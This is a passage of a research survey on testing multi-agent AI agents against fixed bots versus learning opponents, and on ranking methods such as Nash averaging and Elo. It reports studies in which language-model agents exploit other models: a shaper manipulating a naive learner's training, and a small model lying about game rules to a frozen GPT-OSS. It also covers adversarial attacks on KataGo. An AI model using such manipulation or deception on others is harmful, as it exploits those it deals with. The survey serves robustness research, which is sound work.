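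In the final stage, two extortionate agents trained against each other. Two copies of the fixed 5/7 rule would soon defect forever, since neither cooperates after mutual defection. But the trained agents could still adapt. Each made cooperation more rewarding for the other, so both cooperated more within a match, and training then reinforced that change. This stage was unstable with A2C, and some pairs later went back to defecting.

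In the mixed pool, the bots force the learners to keep adapting, which makes them open to extortion, and the learners' attempts to extort each other push both towards cooperation. Matches from early in training fit this account, as learners first tried to extort each other and then cooperated more later in the match.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found a similar process with two separate kinds of learner. "Naive" agents improved their own results, while "learning-aware" agents also took the other player's learning into account. Cooperation emerged in groups that contained both kinds, but not in groups of learning-aware agents alone. In the 2026 experiment, every learner does both, adapting naively within a match and learning across matches how to influence others.

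The staged experiments show that each step can happen, but they are weaker evidence that the steps explain the result in the mixed pool. When the opponent's identity is hidden, habits the agent learns against the few reciprocating bots can also carry over to its matches with learners. Telling the agent who it faces would remove that effect too.

### Does adapting to fixed bots carry over?

The frozen agent had learned to adapt, but this did not prepare it for a learning opponent. It had learned to find the best response to a fixed policy, and its opponent exploited this. The bots were still useful, because without them the learners never developed the adaptation that led to cooperation.

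Xie and colleagues found a similar gap in their hide-and-seek game. One language model that they trained by reinforcement learning had these average payoffs per 50-round match:

| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift bot | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Bot that models the agent's learning | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

Random play averages 0 against any of them, so GPT-5.4 must have been predicting the model's moves. The table doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, since GPT-5.4 may also be a better player in general. There is also no matching result from before the training, so it is unclear whether the training made the model more predictable. Still, the score of 38 against the simple bot predicted the other results very poorly.

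A fixed opponent can also hide a problem that appears only when both players make inferences about each other. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) built an agent for a prisoner's dilemma in which each move sometimes flips by mistake. When the other player defects, the agent estimates whether the defection was intentional. If 10% of moves flip, an agent that was 95% sure its opponent intended to cooperate should conclude that a defection was probably a mistake (68%). If it was only 85% sure, the chance of a mistake drops to 39%, and the agent has reason to retaliate.

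Against tit-for-tat, this agent did better than a version that treated every move as intended, except at the highest noise level, where the two were about equal. Against a copy of itself, it did well at 5% noise, but mutual cooperation fell sharply to 25% of rounds as the noise rose from 10% to 15%. If both copies had kept trying to cooperate, the figure at 15% noise would have been about 72%. Each retaliation was a deliberate defection, which made the other copy more likely to treat later defections as deliberate and retaliate in turn. Tit-for-tat only copies its opponent's last move, so a test against it would have missed this failure.

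### Shaping how a language model learns

Opponent shaping means acting to influence what another player learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested it with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One copy, the naive learner, updated its weights after every 20-round episode to earn more in the next one. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of results from earlier episodes and updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total score across all five. It could therefore learn to give up points early if that changed the naive learner's later behaviour.

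After training, the pairs averaged these points per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The shaper cooperated often at first, then much less. It held that lower rate while its opponent kept cooperating, and finally defected almost every time. When a naive learner was given a count of earlier results in the episode but not the shaper's training, both players scored 1 point.

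The shaper's score is higher than extortion alone could achieve. An opponent that responded well would score at least 1 point per round, since it can always get that by defecting, and this would limit the shaper to about 3.67. The naive learner scored only 0.10, so its learning had failed, possibly because it had almost stopped defecting and so had little evidence that defecting would score more.

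A standard bot test can't detect this weakness. The evaluator clears the agent's memory and keeps its weights fixed between matches, so no opponent can influence what the agent learns from one match to the next. The risk is greater for agents that keep training on their own interactions.

Shaping can benefit both players. In the stag hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate, the shaper led its opponent to the better outcome, while 90% of pairs of naive learners settled on the worse one. But Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each opponent, so the results don't show that one shaper could influence a learner it hadn't trained against.

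### Freezing the agent and training the opponent

Another way to test an agent is to keep it fixed while an opponent learns to play against it. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using a game in which two players divide coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. They do best over time if they are honest about their hands and let the player with the winning hand take all the coins.

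A small model trained against a frozen GPT-OSS 120B set to low reasoning effort began to exploit the larger model after about 50 training steps. In some rounds, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS accepted the claim.

Piche and colleagues then trained a new learner against an agent they had trained with Advantage Alignment. This method encourages an agent to help the other player when the agent's own recent results have been good and to hurt that player when they have been bad. The new learner couldn't exploit this agent and ended up cooperating with it.

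Hard-coded bots had already given some of this information. In a related game without messages, the agent averaged 82.0 points against a bot that always asked for everything, and the bot averaged 86.5. When an unconditional cooperator played the same bot, the cooperator got 68.3 and the bot got 141.7. The agent therefore resists one kind of greed. A learner can search for other weaknesses that nobody thought to write into a bot, such as believing a lie about the rules, though it may miss some. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment training runs produced greedy agents, so a good result for the method doesn't guarantee that every run will produce a good agent.

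Weis and colleagues report no test of this kind for the agents from their mixed pool. Those agents cooperate with the learners they trained with, but a new learner might be able to extort them.

### Fixed opponents as a reference

Even when every player is learning, fixed opponents can help show whether a change is an improvement. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* uses them to test strategy changes for four language-model agents. In each generation, the model that plays the agents also proposes four revisions to each agent's written strategy, using a separate prompt. The system plays every revision and the current strategy against the same saved copies of recent opponents, with the same random numbers, in 64 paired simulations. It adopts a revision only if the average gain is large enough.

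In a sealed-bid auction, agents that used this method finished an average of 0.057 from equilibrium bidding, compared with 0.133 for agents that revised their strategies without such a test. In a game where firms choose how much to produce, the distances were 0.065 and 0.077. Pairing the simulations also halved the variance of the estimated gain in the auction. But the four agents together adopted fewer than one revision per generation, compared with about four without the test, so part of the benefit may come from changing less often. A version that kept the comparison but accepted every revision would help separate the two effects.

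Saved opponents go out of date as the real ones improve. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) replaces them in stages. Candidate programs compete against one frozen opponent until they stop improving, and the best of them becomes the next frozen opponent. The paper ranks candidates only within a stage, because a score against a weak early opponent isn't comparable to one against a later opponent.

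Testing a strategy against saved opponents still can't show how it will do against an opponent that reacts to it. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, illustrate the problem with a pile of eight stones. Players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent takes two, then the player takes two, leaving four. The opponent should now take one. If it takes two instead, the player takes the last two and wins. The player may win this way many times, but the opponent learns from each loss, so the past win rate overstates the chance of winning the next game.

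More data doesn't solve this, because an opponent that corrects its mistake just after the last practice game produces the same practice results as one that never changes. Lyu and Xu prove that if the player decides when to stop practising from those results alone, no procedure can reliably pick a winning strategy while rarely picking one that has stopped working. To do both, the player has to keep the stopping time partly random and secret. Even then, cutting the allowed error rate from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many practice games, compared with about twice as many against an opponent that never changes. The opponent's weakness also has to last through all of those games.

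## How the choice of opponents changes the result

An average score over a set of bots depends on which bots are in the set and how many of them are alike. Suppose two agents each play two bots, with scores between 0 and 1:

| | Bot A | Bot B | Average | Average with a second copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Agent Y | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Y leads at first. Adding a second copy of A puts X ahead, although neither agent has changed and the copy tests nothing new. More generally, if a share w of the matches are against bots like A, X averages w and Y averages 0.7 − 0.3w, so X leads whenever w is above 7/13, or about 54%.

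A lopsided set of opponents can be appropriate. If two thirds of the opponents an agent will meet in practice behave like A, X is the better choice. But evaluators often use whatever bots they can find or write, which makes the weights arbitrary.

### Choosing bots that need different replies

Exact copies of a bot are easy to delete, but near-copies are harder to spot because two bots can play differently and still call for the same reply. For example, paper is the best reply both to a bot that always plays rock and to one that plays rock 80% of the time.

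*ZSC-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for agents that cooperate with unfamiliar partners, selects test partners that require different behavior from the agent. For a cooking game, it generates up to 194 candidate partners by training agents with different rewards, such as a bonus or penalty for picking up onions. It then trains a best response to each candidate, which is an agent that tries to score as high as possible with that candidate. It counts what each best response does during a game and keeps up to 30 candidates whose best responses differ most. It also divides an agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with that partner, so that partners that make high scores easy don't dominate the average.

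An evaluator could do the same with scripted bots, though this would require training a best response to each. The resulting set is varied, but it gives a rare kind of opponent as much weight as a common one.

Duplicate opponents can also make results misleading when several agents compete at once. In *RLRF* (2025), agents compete to write documents that rank highly in search results. The paper warns that a trained agent can appear to outperform each of several copies of a rival when it is no better than they are. It adds one-on-one contests to check for this.

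### Nash averaging

Instead of pruning the list, an evaluator can calculate weights that duplicates don't affect. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a method called Nash averaging. For a bot test, it works like this:

1. Make a table of scores with a row for each agent and a column for each bot.
2. Imagine a game in which one player picks an agent and wants a high score, while the other picks a bot and wants that score to be low. Both may choose at random.
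3. Find the Nash equilibrium of this game. If there are several, use the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly.
4. Give each agent its average score, weighting the bots by their equilibrium probabilities.

In the example above, the equilibrium gives bot A a probability of 7/13, and both agents average 0.54. With any other probability, one of the agents would score more than 0.54. If the evaluator adds a second copy of A, each copy gets a probability of 7/26 and the scores stay the same.

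The weights depend on which agents are in the table, though. Suppose a third agent, Z, scores 0.3 against A and 1.0 against B. The equilibrium probability of A rises to 10/17, because B is now a poor choice for keeping scores down. X and Z tie at 0.59, and Y falls to 0.52. Adding Z puts X ahead of Y, although neither has played another match.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents and 54 Atari video games, counting human players as one agent. The humans tied for first place. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that programs averaged better than humans in earlier work because the set of games favoured the programs.

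Lanctot, Larson and colleagues found in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) that Nash averaging ignores most of the data. With eight agents and the same number of Atari games, it put all its weight on four games and produced a four-way tie for first. When they added human scores and a random player, it again used four games, only one of which was among the original four. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, GPT-4 came first in seven, but Nash averaging gave 86.5% of the weight to the eighth, online shopping, and ranked GPT-4 equal with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

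This follows from step 2, which assumes that someone chooses the tests to make the agents look bad. That assumption is reasonable if opponents in practice will look for an agent's weaknesses, but not if they are ordinary customers or drivers. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes an adversarial view and that an evaluator may have good reason to prefer other weights.

Nash averaging can handle a mixed-motive bot test because the table it uses contains only the agents' scores. It doesn't work for rating all the players from their own payoffs, since such a game can have many unrelated equilibria. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) solve this with a looser kind of equilibrium, in which a shared random process assigns everyone's policies and no player would gain by committing to a single policy beforehand. A policy's rating is the average change in a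 player's payoff from switching to it. Marris and colleagues prove that adding copies of a policy doesn't change these ratings, whatever the number of players. They don't measure whether the rankings are more useful, and say that no general measure for comparing rating methods exists.

### Votes and worst cases

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues prefer to treat evaluation as an election. Each bot or task is a voter that ranks the agents by their scores, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The scores don't need a common scale, so points in one game can count alongside wins in another.

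Some voting rules prevent near-copies of an agent from changing the ranking, but none of the nine rules in the study prevents copies of a bot from doing so. For example, if bot A votes for X and bot B votes for Y, adding a second copy of A breaks the tie in favor of X. Lanctot and colleagues accept this deliberately, arguing that if repeating a test had no effect, an evaluator would have no way to mark it as more important.

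Votes also don't account for margins. X beats Y by 0.6 against bot A, but the vote would be the same if the margin were 0.01. In the Atari data, the same agent came first under all nine voting rules, but an agent called A3C ranked anywhere from second to fifth because it had many first-place votes, which some rules weight more heavily than others.

A simpler option is to report each agent's worst result, as the exploitability score does for the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs. In the example, X's worst result is 0 and Y's is 0.4, however many copies of each bot there are. But the score then depends on a single bot, and adding a new bot can lower it but not raise it.

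The worst case and the average can disagree sharply. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, had 25 algorithms play one another in repeated games with two actions per player, covering 144 possible arrangements of the payoffs. They ranked the algorithms by six measures at three match lengths. These are some of the ranks by average payoff and by worst-case score:

| Algorithm | Average: 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds | Worst case: 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds |
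|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Bully | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 13, 20 |
| EEE | 11, 8, 7 | 9, 4, 2 |
| Q-learning | 17, 17, 7 | 17, 18, 7 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 11, 14, 22 | 11, 16, 23 |

Bully sticks to a demanding policy and relies on its opponent to give in. In the longest matches, it ties for first by average payoff but comes 20th by worst-case payoff, probably because many of the other algorithms eventually learn to give in and a few never do. S++, which switches between ready-made strategies according to whether they can reach a target payoff, does well by both measures. The choice of measure therefore affects the ranking of a robust agent like S++ much less than it affects Bully's.

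### A comparison of eleven learning algorithms

Before 2008, researchers who proposed a learning algorithm for repeated games usually tested it against one or two opponents. In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) compared 11 algorithms on 600 two-player games from 13 families, with 2 to 10 actions per player. Every algorithm played each game against every other algorithm and itself, for a total of 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and only the last 10,000 counted. They scaled all payoffs to between 0 and 1.

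Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms, had the highest average at 0.714. RVσ(t), which gradually shifts its probabilities towards actions that earn higher rewards, averaged 0.710, and the random player averaged 0.480. The difference between Q-learning and RVσ(t) was small enough to be due to chance.

The best algorithm depended heavily on the opponent. Q-learning was the best, or statistically tied for the best, against 8 of the 11 opponents. RVσ(t) was too, but against a different set of eight. Against RVσ(t) itself, the best was an algorithm called determined, a relative of Bully. It finds the equilibrium of the game that gives it the highest payoff and plays its part in that equilibrium forever. Two determined players often do badly together because each may play for a different equilibrium.

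The 11 opponents also included two near-duplicate versions of minimax-Q, a cautious algorithm that maximises its guaranteed payoff. Their results were statistically hard to tell apart in 118 of 143 combinations of opponent and game family. Q-learning was the only best reply to both. Overall, it led RVσ(t) by an average of 0.004 per opponent, or 0.044 in total. If it outscored RVσ(t) by more than 0.044 against one version of minimax-Q, dropping that version would have put RVσ(t) first.

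The kind of game also mattered. Q-learning was among the best algorithms in 10 of the 13 game families. Payoffs fell with game size in five families and rose in five others, although Zawadzki and colleagues had expected larger games to be harder. In games that reward the two players for choosing different actions, some algorithms failed completely in self-play. Two copies of fictitious play, which replies to the average of its opponent's past moves, could get stuck in a cycle, always switching to the same new action and earning nothing.

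Most algorithms earned less against themselves than against others. Q-learning earned more against itself, and it had the highest self-play average. A self-play benchmark would therefore have identified the overall leader but underrated several other algorithms.

These results are weak evidence about quick adaptation, because the algorithms had 90,000 rounds to experiment before scoring began. In Crandall and colleagues' 100-round matches, where every mistake affects the score, Q-learning ranked 17th of 25. The two studies also used different games and opponents, so match length may not fully explain the difference.

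### Ratings from matches between agents

Self-play ratings have the same problem as averages over bots. Developers often save versions of an agent during training, have them play one another, and calculate Elo ratings from the results. If every version plays every other equally often, Elo ranks them by average win rate, so the ranking depends on how many similar versions are in the pool.

Balduzzi and colleagues give win rates for three Go programs that form a cycle. Two are versions of AlphaGo, one relying on its value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on its policy network, which suggests moves. The third is Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Among these three, the policy version has an average win rate of 65% and the value version 55%. If the pool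 contained two more copies of the policy version, the value version would lead by 62.5% to 57.5%. A training run that saves many similar versions could easily create a pool like this.

Elo ratings cannot describe a cycle, because the formula turns the difference between two ratings into a win probability. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs, including these three. The ratings wrongly favoured the policy version over the value version and the value version over Zen.

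Adding copies of an agent can make Elo predictions worse even without a cycle. In an example from Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each agent, the best-fitting Elo ratings predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because most of the data comes from close matches against B. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) found a similar effect in simulated data, where adding eight near-copies to a set of eight agents generally increased the errors in ranking the original eight.

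Changing the weights doesn't always change the ranking much. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) rated ten language models, most of them small, in games ranging from the prisoner's dilemma to Werewolf. A model's score depends on whom it plays, so the study balanced the schedule of opponents and left out self-play. Hidden-role games made up 43% of the competitive matches, but weighting the five families of games equally gave nearly the same overall ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Rankings still differed greatly between individual games. For example, Qwen3-1.7B came first in three games despite coming last overall.

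Ratings against frozen opponents also depend on which opponents are in the pool. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) rates agents in 12 games against frozen opponents from human competition ladders. The agents improved using feedback from matches against the same pool, and according to the paper, their ratings do not measure how they would do against unseen opponents.

### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

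Testing against many strong opponents can still miss a severe weakness. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers froze KataGo and trained an opponent specifically to beat it, rewarding the opponent for winning. Piche and colleagues later did the same with a frozen language model.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. More search doesn't solve the problem, since the adversary could still win when KataGo used ten million visits (steps of looking ahead) per move.

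One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs, so the weakness is not limited to one network.

These results form another cycle, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary would come last in a pool of amateurs but first in a pool of KataGo versions. An evaluator who chose only strong players as test opponents would have excluded the adversary, which exposed KataGo's weakness.

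KataGo's developers tried to remove the weakness by adding positions from the attack to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested two of the resulting networks:

| KataGo network | New adversary's win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |

In both cases, the researchers started from an earlier adversary and trained it further. The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the adversary that beat its predecessor, but a new version of the attack, with a larger and more oblong ring, still beat the network more than half the time.

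The defences had some effect, since the win rates were lower than against the original network. But a test using only the old adversaries would have made the defended networks look much safer than they were.

### From bots to people

Evaluators often use bots because tests with people are slow and expensive, and they hope that agents will rank in the same order with bots as with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) says that researchers rarely test this directly, and describes a planned study with 100 people that would do so.

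The clearest existing comparison comes from *ZSC-Eval*. Its authors had 145 people play the cooking game Overcooked with agents from several training methods, in two kitchens. They ranked five of the methods by score with people and compared that order with the orders from three kinds of artificial partner: *ZSC-Eval*'s own varied partners, networks trained to imitate recorded human play, and agents trained by self-play. In the table, 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

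| Kitchen | Artificial partners | Rank correlation with people, all five methods | Without the self-play method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Varied | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coordination Ring | Human imitators | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit | Varied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Human imitators | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | 0.10 | −0.80 |

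The last column is recalculated from the published ranks without the method that trains an agent only by self-play. That method came last with every kind of partner, including people, so keeping it in raises all the correlations. Among the other four methods in Counter Circuit, the ones that ranked best and worst with people swapped places when the partners were self-play agents.

The ranking obtained with the varied partners predicted the human ranking well in both kitchens, which supports choosing partners by the replies they require. But with only five methods, a random order has about a 4% chance of a correlation of 0.90 or more, and the ranking of four is even weaker evidence. The partners were also learned rather than scripted, and the game is purely cooperative, so the result may not carry over to games where players can exploit each other.

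Agents can rank similarly with two sets of partners but score differently. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested Overcooked agents with artificial partners and with 40 people. Scores were generally lower with people, which the paper attributes to differences in how much Overcooked experience the participants had.

For mixed-motive games, the evidence comes mostly from tests of S++. *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014) paired people, S++ and an older learning algorithm with both people and algorithms in four games. S++ did about as well with people as people did with each other, and the older algorithm did worse. When the partner was S++, the older algorithm again came last. The two algorithms therefore ranked in the same order with both kinds of partner, but with only two algorithms, this could easily happen by chance.

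Crandall and colleagues later found that although S++ ranked first among the 25 algorithms they tested, it did not consistently establish cooperation with people. People had the same difficulty with one another. Allowing players to send messages before each round doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and a version of S++ that could send and understand a fixed set of messages. The matches among the 25 algorithms did not include messages, so they could not have shown how important messages would be with people.

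Simulated people can predict results better in some settings outside games. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compares five AI interviewers on three topics, both in simulated studies and in studies with people. The simulated and human results had a correlation of at least 0.74 on 10 of 12 measures. However, the simulated interviewees are language models rather than scripted bots, and each correlation uses only 15 points, several of which share an interviewer or a topic.

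### From bots to new learning agents

There is even less evidence on whether success against fixed bots predicts success against agents that learn. In one reversal, Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek model easily beat a simple bot but lost to GPT-5.4. No published study seems to rank many agents against both a fixed set of bots and a group of newly trained learners.

The comparisons of learning algorithms suggest one reason to expect different rankings against different opponents. Determined never adapts, but it was the best reply to the adaptive algorithm RVσ(t). Like the extortionate agents that Weis and colleagues trained, it leaves an adaptive opponent no better option than to give in. Bully benefited in the same way in Crandall and colleagues' longest matches. Stubbornness can't make a bot give in if the bot ignores the other player.

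Reactive bots can reproduce part of how a learning opponent responds to an agent, but their rules are fixed. Tit-for-tat responds to a stubborn defector the same way in round 1,000 as in round 2, while a learner may give in after a hundred rounds, or after ten thousand. To measure how an agent affects its opponents' learning, an evaluator would need to include opponents that learn and run the matches long enough for them to change.
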